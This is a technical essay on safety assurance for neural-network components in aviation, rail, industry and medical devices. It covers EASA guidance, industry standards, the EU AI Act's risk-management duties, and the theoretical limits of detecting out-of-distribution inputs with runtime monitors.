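The guidance bases its one-in-a-billion limit on accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together may cause at most one serious accident per ten million flight hours. The guidance assumes that an aeroplane has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divides this limit equally among them, so each may occur at most once per billion flight hours. A condition that nobody has listed gets no share of the limit, and nobody calculates its probability.

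*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) sets out the usual sequence under ARP4761A, the industry guideline for safety assessment. Engineers assess the hazards of the aircraft and its systems, then the proposed design, and finally the finished design. The paper also presents a tool that uses a language model to propose further hazard scenarios. The tool earns no certification credit, and analysts must review each scenario before adding it to the hazard log.

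A list of effects can come close to complete, while a list of scenarios, as in ISO 21448, cannot. The single entry "the landing system gives a wrong position and nobody notices" covers fog, a dirty lens and causes no one has imagined. Engineers must also calculate each effect's probability, which is difficult for a neural network. For a pump they combine measured failure rates, but nobody has such rates for a network's errors under unforeseen threats. Testing cannot supply them directly, since demonstrating a probability of one in a billion would take billions of flight hours.

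### Why tracing stops at the weights

Even for ordinary software, regulators require a development process whose strictness depends on the assurance level, rather than a failure probability. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D.

Much of this work consists of tracing requirements to code and tests. If a landing system must mark its output as invalid when the radio altimeter fails, an engineer can trace that requirement through the design to the code that implements it and the test that checks that code. Every line of code must also trace back to a requirement, which exposes code that does something the requirements don't call for. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in every decision in the code can change that decision's outcome by itself.

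In a neural network, engineers can trace requirements only a short way into the design. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee that is writing a new standard for machine learning in aviation, explains that people cannot directly understand a trained model's design or trace its machine-produced details to functional needs. No engineer can say which requirement a particular weight serves. Measuring test coverage of the code doesn't help much, because the program that runs a network consists mainly of loops of multiplication and addition, and a single image can execute nearly all of it whether the network's answer is right or wrong.

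*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives a further reason, that a neural network does not reliably give the same output for the same input, but this is mostly wrong for the networks discussed here. Once the weights are fixed, the same image gives the same output, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. The paper also quotes a better formulation from a study by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". Engineers can require a network to find the runway in 99% of images and measure whether it does, but they cannot identify the part of the design that produces this result.

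Tracing has served aviation well. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. That record depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight control software pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor reported too steep an angle. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. Boeing's repaired software compares two sensors and stays inactive if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. This check works much like a runtime monitor, regardless of what damaged the sensor.

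### What EASA asks of a learned component

In place of tracing, EASA uses learning assurance, which *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) describes as the equivalent of development assurance for ordinary software. EASA sets it out in Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024. Level 1 systems assist a human, and Level 2 systems work with one as a team. The concept paper consists largely of objectives for companies seeking approval.

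Applicants start with a safety assessment, which extends the usual hazard analysis to cover the specific characteristics of machine learning. In a paper for a meeting of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking whether the test evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how it connects to the safety assessment.

They also define the ODD of the learned component. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, report that EASA's guidelines require applicants to demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD (objectives DM-08 and LM-16). Ten parameters with ten settings each make ten billion combinations, so nobody can test them one by one. As with the stop-sign detector, coverage is complete only for the parameters the applicant chose. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based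 Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives developers no further guidance on defining the ODD.

For the trained model, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) lists what EASA wants to see: tests against a formal specification, evidence that the model is stable and robust across the whole ODD, and "quantifiable generalization bounds". A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can do on new images than on its test images. In one simple form, if a network has an error rate of $\hat{R}$ on $n$ independent test images, then with confidence $1-\delta$ its true error rate $R$ satisfies

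$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 100,000 test images and 99.9% confidence, the last term of the bound is about 0.6 percentage points. A network that errs on 1% of the test images therefore errs on at most about 1.6% of new images, if they come from the same distribution as the test images. An unforeseen threat breaks this condition, so the bound no longer applies.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* also points out that no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour over a large input space. In some cases engineers can use mathematical proof instead. For example, the program Reluplex proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Those networks take a few numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers can define "far away and slow" and prove what the network does in every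 such case. There is no such definition for a runway or a pedestrian in a camera image.

EASA also wants the system to monitor itself in operation, checking that its inputs stay within the limits for which the applicant has shown good performance, and that its outputs and confidence stay within set limits. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, summarise the certification guidance as requiring supervision of the environmental conditions and a check that they match the training distribution.

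The two checks differ a good deal in difficulty. If the ODD permits flights between 10 am and 2 pm, as in Torens and Gupta's example, a clock is enough to check this. But an aircraft may fly at a permitted time and height, in permitted weather, over a snow-covered town when the training images showed snow only over fields. Although every parameter is in range, the image is unfamiliar. Detecting this requires a learned score like those that Lee and colleagues or Henzinger and colleagues developed. EASA sets no maximum miss rate for such a score.

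Applicants must also record operational data for later analysis. After a landing, engineers can reconstruct the aircraft's true path from other instruments and go back through the images to find wrong position estimates that the monitor accepted. This lets them measure the miss rate on threats that nobody foresaw, but only after aircraft have met them. Recordings may reveal less about a system that looks for other aircraft, because an aircraft that the network overlooked can go unnoticed unless a person finds it in the images or another sensor picked it up.

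The last group of objectives concerns safety risk mitigation. Applicants must add a layer of protection, such as an independent monitor that hands over to a conventional system, only if they judge that the other measures leave too much risk. Much of the remaining risk may come from threats they have not thought of, and that part is the hardest to estimate.

### How much a monitor can lower the network's assurance level

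EASA examined monitoring in more detail with Daedalean, which develops flight control software. They published the results in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), although the project ran from July 2020 to May 2021. The report's main example is a network that finds other aircraft in camera images. Daedalean had a commercial interest in certifying such a product, and the report carries a disclaimer that it creates no expectations about future approvals.

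Cima and colleagues call it "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteed performance on new data that the inputs fit the distribution identified during development, because the generalisation bound depends on this condition. They therefore make OOD detection a required part of the argument for the network's performance. The guarantee is only as reliable as the monitor's ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs, which nobody can measure in advance for unforeseen threats.

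Cima and colleagues determine assurance levels by starting from the whole system. They define the hazards to which the network contributes, then assign levels to the network and the components around it. One of these components, a tracker, combines detections from successive images. It can discard most errors that appear only in scattered images, but it cannot correct an error that persists, such as one caused by snow frozen onto a stop sign.

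The rules for dividing assurance levels come from ARP4754A, the guideline for developing aircraft systems. If a catastrophe can happen only when two independent components both go wrong, developers may build one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. In principle, they could therefore build a neural network to level C if they paired it with a simple, independent monitor built to level A. This is a form of safety credit, the reduction in claimed risk that an assessor accepts because the monitor is present.

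ARP4754A bases the credit on the architecture and does not require a miss rate. That makes sense for a monitor that catches every dangerous output unless it is faulty, such as a comparison of two sensors. An OOD monitor can work as designed and still accept wrong outputs. If it accepts one in five dangerous outputs, the network alone can cause the catastrophe in those cases, and the premise that both components must fail no longer holds. Independence is also doubtful if the developers fit the monitor to the same training images as the network, because both then have the same gaps.

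Daedalean described its traffic detection work as on a path to certification and named Honeywell and Avidyne as partners. EASA continued to treat such systems as examples of what its rules should cover. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by EASA representative Waller, lists visual traffic detection among the use cases. EASA's 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators describes AI assistance for aircrew as an application the industry is exploring and names no certified detector.

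### From guidance to binding rules

The concept paper has no legal force by itself, but it can become binding within a single certification project. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives, and neither definitive nor detailed guidance. In April 2022, after a company proposed to embed a neural network in an aircraft system, EASA issued a special condition, which is an extra requirement for features that the existing code does not cover. The special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), refers to the code for small aeroplanes and requires the applicant to show compliance with each applicable objective in Issue 01 of the concept paper, the version then current. An applicant seeking to certify a traffic detector for a small aeroplane would probably have to provide this kind of evidence.

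EASA published its first proposal for general rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It is a notice of proposed amendment (NPA), so it is not binding until EASA or the European Commission adopts rules based on it. According to EASA, it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the requirements of the EU AI Act. In its plan for the rulemaking task, EASA names Issue 02 of the concept paper as the basis, which suggests continuity.

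EASA described the proposal in more detail to the training publisher Halldale, whose *Navigating the Runway* reports that it initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be and bans certified systems from learning in operation. This ban helps runtime monitoring because designers fit a monitor to the internal values of one particular network, and its threshold could soon be wrong if the network kept changing. The proposal also addresses how systems behave on data from outside their intended domain, and it requires organisations to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records. EASA's account gives no figure for how many unfamiliar inputs a monitor must catch.

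The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view in the same article. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track how they reach a decision, and warns that an AI system may give invented answers at the limits of its ODD without alerting the user. A monitor that raises an alarm at those limits would partly address the second concern. But the pilot would then have to take over, perhaps late in an approach, and EASA itself notes that merely having a human "in the loop" is not enough.

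Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet responded to them (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. It was planned for 2026 (AIN, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025) but had not appeared by September. The first two notices of 2026 cover an update of aerodrome rules (NPA 2026-01, listed in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*) and environmental protection (EASA, *NPA 2026-02*, 2026).

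EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. Like Issue 02, it is guidance without legal force. EASA (2026) extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules. It also adds Level 3, advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. Level 3 is the addition that most affects monitors. At Levels 1 and 2, a person on board can take over after an alarm, but a Level 3 system may need an automatic fallback that works under the same unfamiliar conditions that caused the alarm.

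### The industry standard and the FAA

Regulators usually rely on industry standards for technical detail. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing the standard for machine learning, which will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running neural networks, reports that compliance with this standard is expected to count as compliance with the future European rules.

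The work is running late. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE invited more that August in its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), when the committee still aimed to publish in June 2026. The working group's EUROCAE page, *WG-114*, now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026 and announces a meeting for 7 December. Use cases and supporting information are due in mid-2027.

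The August 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, and it excludes any component that needs an assurance level above C. SAE International and EUROCAE present the limit on assurance level as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limit also offers some protection against unanticipated hazards that no monitor detects, because it restricts the harm the network can do. On a large aeroplane, a level C component on its own should cause nothing worse than a major failure condition.

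The limit is less protective elsewhere. For the smallest single-engine aeroplanes, FAA guidance accepts one catastrophic failure per million flight hours and allows level C software where the failure could be catastrophic, so the limit alone may not keep neural networks out of life-critical functions on these aircraft. On larger aircraft, developers can also reach level C by adding an independent monitor, but the design's safety then depends again on what the monitor misses.

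The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, whose behaviour is fixed before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA intends to begin with lower-risk uses, gain experience and rely on existing certification processes and industry standards where it can. The roadmap is a plan of work, so it sets no requirements for monitors.

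### Runtime assurance and the measurable boundary

ASTM F3269, a standard from the American organisation ASTM International, allows developers to use a function too complex for conventional assurance, such as a neural network, if they surround it with parts that they have verified. In this arrangement, called runtime assurance, a safety monitor tracks the aircraft's state. When the state reaches a set boundary, a switch transfers control from the complex function to a simpler backup. The standard first appeared in 2017 for drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to other aircraft.

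Take a drone that must not leave a permitted area, with a neural network steering it. The monitor needs the distance $d$ to the edge of the area, the speed $v$ towards it, the delay $t$ before the backup takes effect, the braking deceleration $a$ and the largest expected position error $e$. It switches as soon as

$$d \le v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e$$

At 20 metres per second, the drone must allow 65 metres to stop: 10 metres for a half-second delay, 50 metres to brake at 4 metres per second squared, and 5 metres for position error. If the drone is still flying towards the edge under the network's control at that distance, the backup brakes. The calculation uses neither the camera image nor anything inside the network, so the monitor makes the same measurement and responds in the same way whether the cause is fog, a manipulated image or a threat no engineer has imagined.

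F-16 fighters have a system that works on the same principle. It compares the predicted path of a recovery manoeuvre with a terrain map and takes control at the last moment when the manoeuvre would still clear the ground. It has saved unconscious pilots without needing to detect that they were unconscious.

Engineers don't need examples of a hazard to set the monitor's boundary, because physics determines it. But they must be able to measure the hazard's dangerous effect independently of the network, and soon enough to act. For a vision-based landing system, a satellite receiver can supply a second position. If the two positions differ by more than a set amount, the monitor rejects the network's output, whatever the cause of the error. But one reason to install a camera system is to have a position when satellite signals fail or are jammed, and the monitor then has no second position to compare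 while the aircraft is depending on the network.

A traffic detector is harder still to protect. The danger is that the network misses an approaching aircraft, which leaves no output to check. Radio transponders reveal some traffic, but the camera is most needed for aircraft that carry none. Radar could detect those too, but few small aircraft can accommodate its weight and power needs. Without a second sensor, the monitor has only the image and the network's internal values to test whether the image is unfamiliar, and no physical law determines the threshold for that test.

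Even a measurable boundary covers only effects that somebody has listed. The drone's monitor keeps the drone inside the permitted area but does nothing about a crane put up there last week. The same threat can also make the backup fail, for example if the backup brakes using a position sensor that the threat has disturbed.

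## What other sectors and the EU AI Act require

Factories and chemical plants follow IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems and the basis for ISO 26262 and the railway standards. The standard defines a safety function as one that keeps equipment safe "in respect of a specific hazardous event". An example is a trip, a device that cuts the heating to a chemical reactor before it bursts. Engineers work out how much the function has to reduce the risk and assign it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. A function that is rarely needed must fail in fewer than one in 10 demands at SIL 1, and the limit is ten times lower at each higher level.

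In IEC 61508, a safety function always has a named event, but that event can be as broad as aviation's failure conditions. For example, a thermometer can detect that a reactor is overheating, whatever the cause. The standard is much less helpful when the safety function has to recognise something in an image. Its 2010 edition barely mentions AI, except to advise against using it to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

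### Sorting AI by its use and by how well engineers can verify it

ISO and its sister organisation IEC took up the subject in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts AI first by what it does (the examples here are illustrative):

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
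|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, can decide automatically | A network that stops a press when it detects a hand |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, cannot decide automatically | A network that reports faults in the safety system |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop a safety system | A tool that proposes test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network that controls a reactor's heating, with a separate trip |
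| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A network that plans staff rotas |

The second scale is about verification. Class I technology fits the existing safety standards. Class II does not fully fit them, but developers can close the gap with additional methods. Class III has no known suitable methods, and TR 5469 offers no way to reduce its risk sufficiently at any level from A1 to C. One product can contain several classes. For example, the C++ libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely Class II or III.

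A learned monitor that triggers the fallback by itself probably belongs at A1. For it to reach Class II, its developers need methods that show it has the required properties. If one of those properties is catching errors under unforeseen threats, they cannot test for it directly.

It is easier to take the network out of the safety function and have conventional software or hardware supervise it, which moves it to level C. Suppose a network controls the reactor's heating and a conventional trip fails once in 500 demands. If the network lets the reactor overheat once in ten years, the trip fails to stop it about once in 5,000 years. An unforeseen change in the raw material might make the network overheat the reactor once a year. The trip would be as reliable as before, but the accident rate would rise to about once in 500 years. Supervision limits the damage from an unforeseen threat, but the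 calculated risk still depends on how often the network makes mistakes.

According to TR 5469, any one of three such architectures is enough: a detector that switches to a conventional back-up, a supervisor that keeps the network's outputs within limits, or several networks that vote. If the limits are too tight, the network just follows the limiter and serves no purpose. The supervisor also has to act early when the equipment responds slowly. A reactor, for example, may go on heating for minutes after the power is off, and the drone needs room to brake.

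Engineers can calculate a safe range for heating power but not for the answer "no pedestrian", so for perception the report turns to detecting unfamiliar inputs. It warns that simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to find gaps in the training data. If the monitor is learned, developers have to consider how independent it is from the network. They should also consider performance benchmarks for monitors, though the report sets no figure. Planned tests are meant to cover the "known knowns", while real-world testing and incident reports are meant to uncover what nobody knew about.

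According to BSI's project description, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series will add requirements because existing functional safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively. The scope of Part 1 includes conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. DIN still listed Part 1 as a project in May 2026. Part 3 will contain worked examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

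### Driverless trains

Railway standards offer less guidance on learned components. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports that EN 50126, the sector's general safety standard, does not address them, and that EN 50716, the 2023 standard for railway software, describes the difficulties only in general terms, in an annex.

The German project safe.trAIn tried to build a safety argument anyway, for a driverless regional train whose neural network has to detect obstacles on the track. At 100 km/h, a train that brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared needs about 480 metres to stop, so the network and any monitor must handle obstacles that fill only a few pixels. DIN reports that the consortium developed the driverless system as a concept and validated it virtually.

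*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) presents the project's method, which starts from a list of known ways AI can undermine safety. The list for the train has 22 entries, including wrong labels, overfitting and a poorly specified ODD. For each entry, the team writes requirements it can check, often a measurement with a threshold, and collects evidence that the train meets them. Zeller and Schnitzer admit that a concern's effect on the whole train is not always clear, so experts have to judge where to set the threshold.

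Three entries require a monitor during operation. "Unreliability in corner cases" requires a detector that reliably recognises scenarios absent from the training data. "Uncertainty concerns" requires reliable runtime monitoring, and "data drift" requires a monitor that detects when performance falls or the inputs change.

This list has an advantage over a list of threats such as fog, snow and fallen trees, because it has an entry for scenarios that nobody sampled. But the project did not supply sufficient evidence for that entry. Zeller and Schnitzer write that safe.trAIn could not demonstrate that it had dealt with corner cases. It did not address uncertainty at all, and it did not apply published drift detection methods to the train. An abstract for a talk by Lennart Kilian of Siemens Mobility, on the website of the SCSC, a British club for safety engineers, is more positive and credits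 the project with "routes to a viable safety case", though for unfamiliar obstacles such a route still needs a detector that works.

The team also dropped one entry, "concept drift", because it expected that obstacles would not change much and humans would not evolve during the life of a train. This is true of humans, but obstacles can change over the thirty years or more that regional trains often run. Electric scooters, for example, were not found on level crossings thirty years ago.

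### Medical devices and slow drift

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers monitoring after release in more detail than railway standards do. In nonbinding draft guidance of January 2025, it recommended that makers of AI-enabled devices describe how they will collect performance data, detect changes, correct the device and inform users. Makers are legally required, however, to report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed, normally within 30 days. They can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, such as retraining, along with the device.

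This kind of monitoring is meant to detect drift. Hodge and colleagues describe one form, covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes while the right answer for each input stays the same. Suppose a hospital buys a new X-ray machine whose images have slightly more contrast, and a network that used to miss 5% of tumours now misses 8%. If the hospital takes 2,000 images a month and 2% of the patients have a tumour, it sees 40 cases a month. By a standard calculation, it would need about 480 cases, or a year's worth, for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical confidence. Doctors must also first establish by other means which patients had tumours.

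The maker can find out sooner by looking at the inputs, which it can check without waiting for a diagnosis. Suppose a monitor scores how unusual each image is, and the new machine raises the average score by 0.3 standard deviations. Over 1,000 images, that is more than nine times the expected random variation of the average, so the change is obvious within weeks. A threshold that used to reject 5% of single images now rejects only about 9%, because hardly any image is unusual by itself.

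Drift monitoring can miss a single unfamiliar image. If one patient has a rare implant that hides a tumour from the network, the average of 1,000 scores hardly changes. Good drift monitoring is therefore no evidence that a device can stop one unsafe output. To do that, a runtime monitor has to reject the image before a doctor relies on the result. Some devices have a simple version of this, such as IDx-DR, a detector of diabetic eye disease that the FDA authorised in 2018. It checks the quality of the photographs and gives no diagnosis if they are too poor. Like the image check in the stop-sign example, this guards only against a known threat.

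### Does a duty to manage foreseeable risks cover unforeseen threats?

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and covers many sectors at once. Its strictest product requirements fall on "high-risk" systems, and they apply to the provider, normally the company that develops the system and sells it. The provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition of the amended text, lists four steps:

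- identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights
- estimate the risks in intended use and under foreseeable misuse
- evaluate other risks that emerge from data gathered after the sale
- adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks identified in the first step

Read narrowly, this requirement doesn't cover unforeseen threats until they have occurred. The maker of a surgical robot could list smoke, blood on the lens and poor light as risks, take measures against each, and have no duty to guard against a new surgical dye that causes errors in the neural network processing the robot's camera images. The fourth step supports this reading because it refers back only to the first. The third step adds new risks, but only those identified from data on systems already in use.

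The wider reading depends on how risk is defined. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, without reference to a cause. Any engineer can foresee that the network will one day receive input unlike its training data and guide an instrument to the wrong place, so that risk is foreseeable even if nobody foresaw the specific threat, the dye.

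The wider reading fits the legislation better. The European Commission's *Recital 65*, which explains Article 9, includes risks from the interaction between a system and its environment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks inherent to AI that the Act addresses. A provider could object that a measure against anything unfamiliar is hardly "targeted", and that Article 9 covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by informing users. Some monitors do catch unfamiliar inputs, which weakens the second objection.

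But even under the wider reading, Article 9 requires little evidence. Providers must test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand, and the article gives no values. The surgical robot's maker could choose a maximum miss rate of 5%, measure the rate on smoke and blood, and still not know the rate for the dye.

Article 15 of the Act depends less on foresight. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. The accompanying recital adds "unexpected situations" and suggests mechanisms that safely interrupt operation when certain anomalies occur or the system leaves predetermined boundaries. This nearly describes a runtime monitor with a fallback, but it is only an example in a recital, and recitals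 help to interpret the law without creating duties of their own.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data after the sale. A threat that shows up in this data becomes a known risk, which the provider must address in the next round of risk management. The Commission was going to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan, but under the amendment it will publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

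Providers may find more practical guidance in CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard that went out for comment in May. If the Commission accepts the final version as a harmonised standard, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers.

A learned monitor can also fall under these rules. The amendment defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure endangers them. A learned OOD detector in a surgical robot fits the first part. If the robot needs an outside assessment before sale, the detector is also a high-risk AI system, and its provider has to manage the risk that it misses an OOD input.

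### Cars, aircraft and the postponed dates

Most of this does not apply directly to cars, aircraft or trains. The Act lists the laws on these products separately, in Section B of Annex I, and only a few of its articles apply to them. The EU is instead supposed to add requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 to the sector laws. Under the amendment, this is expected only "in due course". For aviation, the amendment requires the Commission to take the requirements into account when it adopts certain new rules, and EASA's 2025 proposal is part of the response.

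Article 72 lies outside that range, so the aviation clauses do not include its duty to monitor after the sale. The amendment also moved machinery to Section B, but it requires the Commission to write both sets of duties, including Article 72, into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. A factory robot may therefore come under an explicit AI monitoring duty before a car or an aircraft does, although cars and aircraft have their own monitoring rules.

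Medical devices remain directly under the Act. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the requirements for high-risk AI in such products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A surgical robot launched in July 2028 could therefore remain on sale for years without the risk management that Article 9 requires, although the medical device rules would still apply to it.

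## What theory says about detecting threats without examples

None of the standards and laws described so far sets a maximum miss rate for unforeseen threats, partly because a method that has only examples of normal operation cannot mathematically guarantee a miss rate for every possible threat. Guarantees become possible once designers assume something about the threats, so it matters a lot whether anyone can check the assumption.

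### Why every monitor misses some threat

Let $P$ be the distribution of normal inputs, the ones the network meets in its ordinary work. The designers have examples from $P$ and no others. Whatever score they choose, the threshold divides all possible inputs into a region $R$ that the monitor rejects and a remainder that it accepts. They set the threshold so that the monitor rejects a small share $\alpha$ of normal inputs:

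$$P(R) = \alpha$$

In this theory, a false alarm is a rejected normal input and a miss is an accepted input from a threat. The two rates match the false alarm rate and miss rate used so far if the network is right about every normal input and wrong about every input under the threat. (Real networks also make errors on normal inputs, which the theory leaves out.)

Let $Q$ be the distribution of inputs under some threat. The monitor's miss rate for it is $1 - Q(R)$. To construct a threat that the monitor never catches, take the normal inputs and leave out those in $R$. For any set of inputs $A$,

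$$Q(A) = \frac{P(A \setminus R)}{1-\alpha}$$

Then $Q(R) = 0$, so the miss rate is 100%. $Q$ also differs from $P$, because $P(R) > 0$. Changing the score or threshold changes $R$, but the same construction works unless the monitor rejects everything.

A threat can consist entirely of inputs that also occur in normal operation, as $Q$ does, because the same image can call for different responses. For example, a close crop of a stop sign on the back of a truck can match, pixel for pixel, a crop of one on a post. The accepted region usually also contains inputs that normal operation never produces, such as those in the corner of Henzinger and colleagues' box that no training image came near.

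Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved a related result for monitors that use the exact $P$. Such a monitor still reduces each input to a score, and many inputs share the same score. A threat can therefore change the distribution of inputs without changing the distribution of scores. The monitor then rejects inputs from the threat as often as normal ones, which is no better than guessing.

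In one of their examples, each input consists of two independent numbers with a standard normal distribution, and the monitor's score is the probability density. This score depends only on the input's distance from the centre, so a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate rejects every input more than 2.45 from the centre. The threat moves every input onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. A plot of a few dozen of these inputs would clearly show the line, but the monitor checks one input at a time and still rejects only 5% of them.

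The proof doesn't apply to monitors that use something besides $P$, such as the drone's braking distance in the aviation example.

### What a monitor can learn from normal inputs

If threats never overlapped with normal inputs, exact knowledge of $P$ would be enough, because the monitor could reject every input that has zero probability under $P$. But designers have to estimate $P$ from a finite sample, and a tiny error can make threats look normal. In a simplified version of a calculation by Zhang and colleagues, suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 100 threat images. If the estimate wrongly gives the threat images 0.01% of the total probability, each of them gets a slightly higher probability than any normal image. Standard tests of the estimate would hardly reveal the error, because the average log-probability of normal images falls only from −13.8155 under $P$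 to −13.8156 under the estimate.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied whether more data solves the problem. They call OOD detection learnable for a set of pairs of $P$ and $Q$ if a single method's error approaches the best achievable error for every pair as the number of normal examples grows. OOD detection is not learnable if the set contains every possible pair. Even if pairs where $P$ and $Q$ overlap are excluded, it is still not learnable with the kinds of rule that neural networks normally represent, unless the number of possible inputs is finite.

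Digital images technically meet that condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. A guarantee that depends on eventually seeing the normal ones among them is of little use for a real training set.

Fang and colleagues also found more useful conditions. When the set contains only a finite number of normal distributions, OOD detection is learnable if and only if, for each one, a single rule can do nearly as well as possible on the normal inputs and on every threat that might accompany them. This condition, which they call compatibility, restricts the possible threats as much as the monitor. Another sufficient condition combines the existence of an error-free rule with limits on density, so that normal inputs and threats together fill the space fairly evenly and no threat is concentrated in a very small part of it.

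They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work universally. They leave open whether threats that closely resemble normal inputs can be detected.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, considered these results too pessimistic and relaxed the definition. In their weaker version, a method may keep collecting normal examples until it has enough, even if nobody can say beforehand how many that will be. This turns several negative results into positive ones:

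| Assumption | Can a method learn from normal inputs alone? |
|---|---|
| Threats never overlap with normal inputs | Not in general |
| Threats keep a known minimum distance from normal inputs | Yes |
| No overlap, and either normal inputs or threats have a density that is smooth to a known degree | Yes |
| No overlap, and normal inputs form a convex region (one that contains every point between any two of its points) | Not in general, in two or more dimensions |
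| No overlap, a convex region, and normal inputs spread over it with a density | Yes, but nobody can fix the number of examples in advance |

Designers can set the number of examples in advance if they know either the distance or the smoothness and know a limit on the size of the normal region.

Garov and Chaudhuri prove the surprising result in the first row using rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. A learner can't identify the exception from any finite sample of normal inputs. The result also disproves a conjecture from an earlier conference paper by Fang and colleagues. Learning may do little better than accepting every input. If 10% of inputs come from threats, a monitor that accepts everything is wrong 10% of the time, and no learning method can guarantee an average error below 9% in all cases without overlap.

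In the method for the second row, the monitor accepts a new input only when it lies within a distance $r$ of a training example. If no threat comes within $r$ of any normal input, the monitor never misses a threat. Its false alarms decline as the examples fill the normal region, but the number of examples needed grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. If ten are enough to cover a line, a square needs about 100 and a region in 20 dimensions about $10^{20}$. Feature-based monitors often read hundreds of internal values. Normal inputs may occupy only a small part of that space, which would greatly reduce the number of examples needed, but that is a further assumption.

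### Conformal calibration and the false alarm rate

Designers can get a guarantee for false alarms with far fewer examples. The method is conformal calibration, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analysed for this purpose. The designers fit any score $s$, then apply it to $n$ further normal inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that they did not use for fitting. When a new input $x$ arrives, the monitor computes

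$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \le s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where the symbol # counts the calibration inputs that look at least as unusual as $x$ (low scores indicate unusual inputs). The monitor rejects $x$ if $p(x) \le \alpha$.

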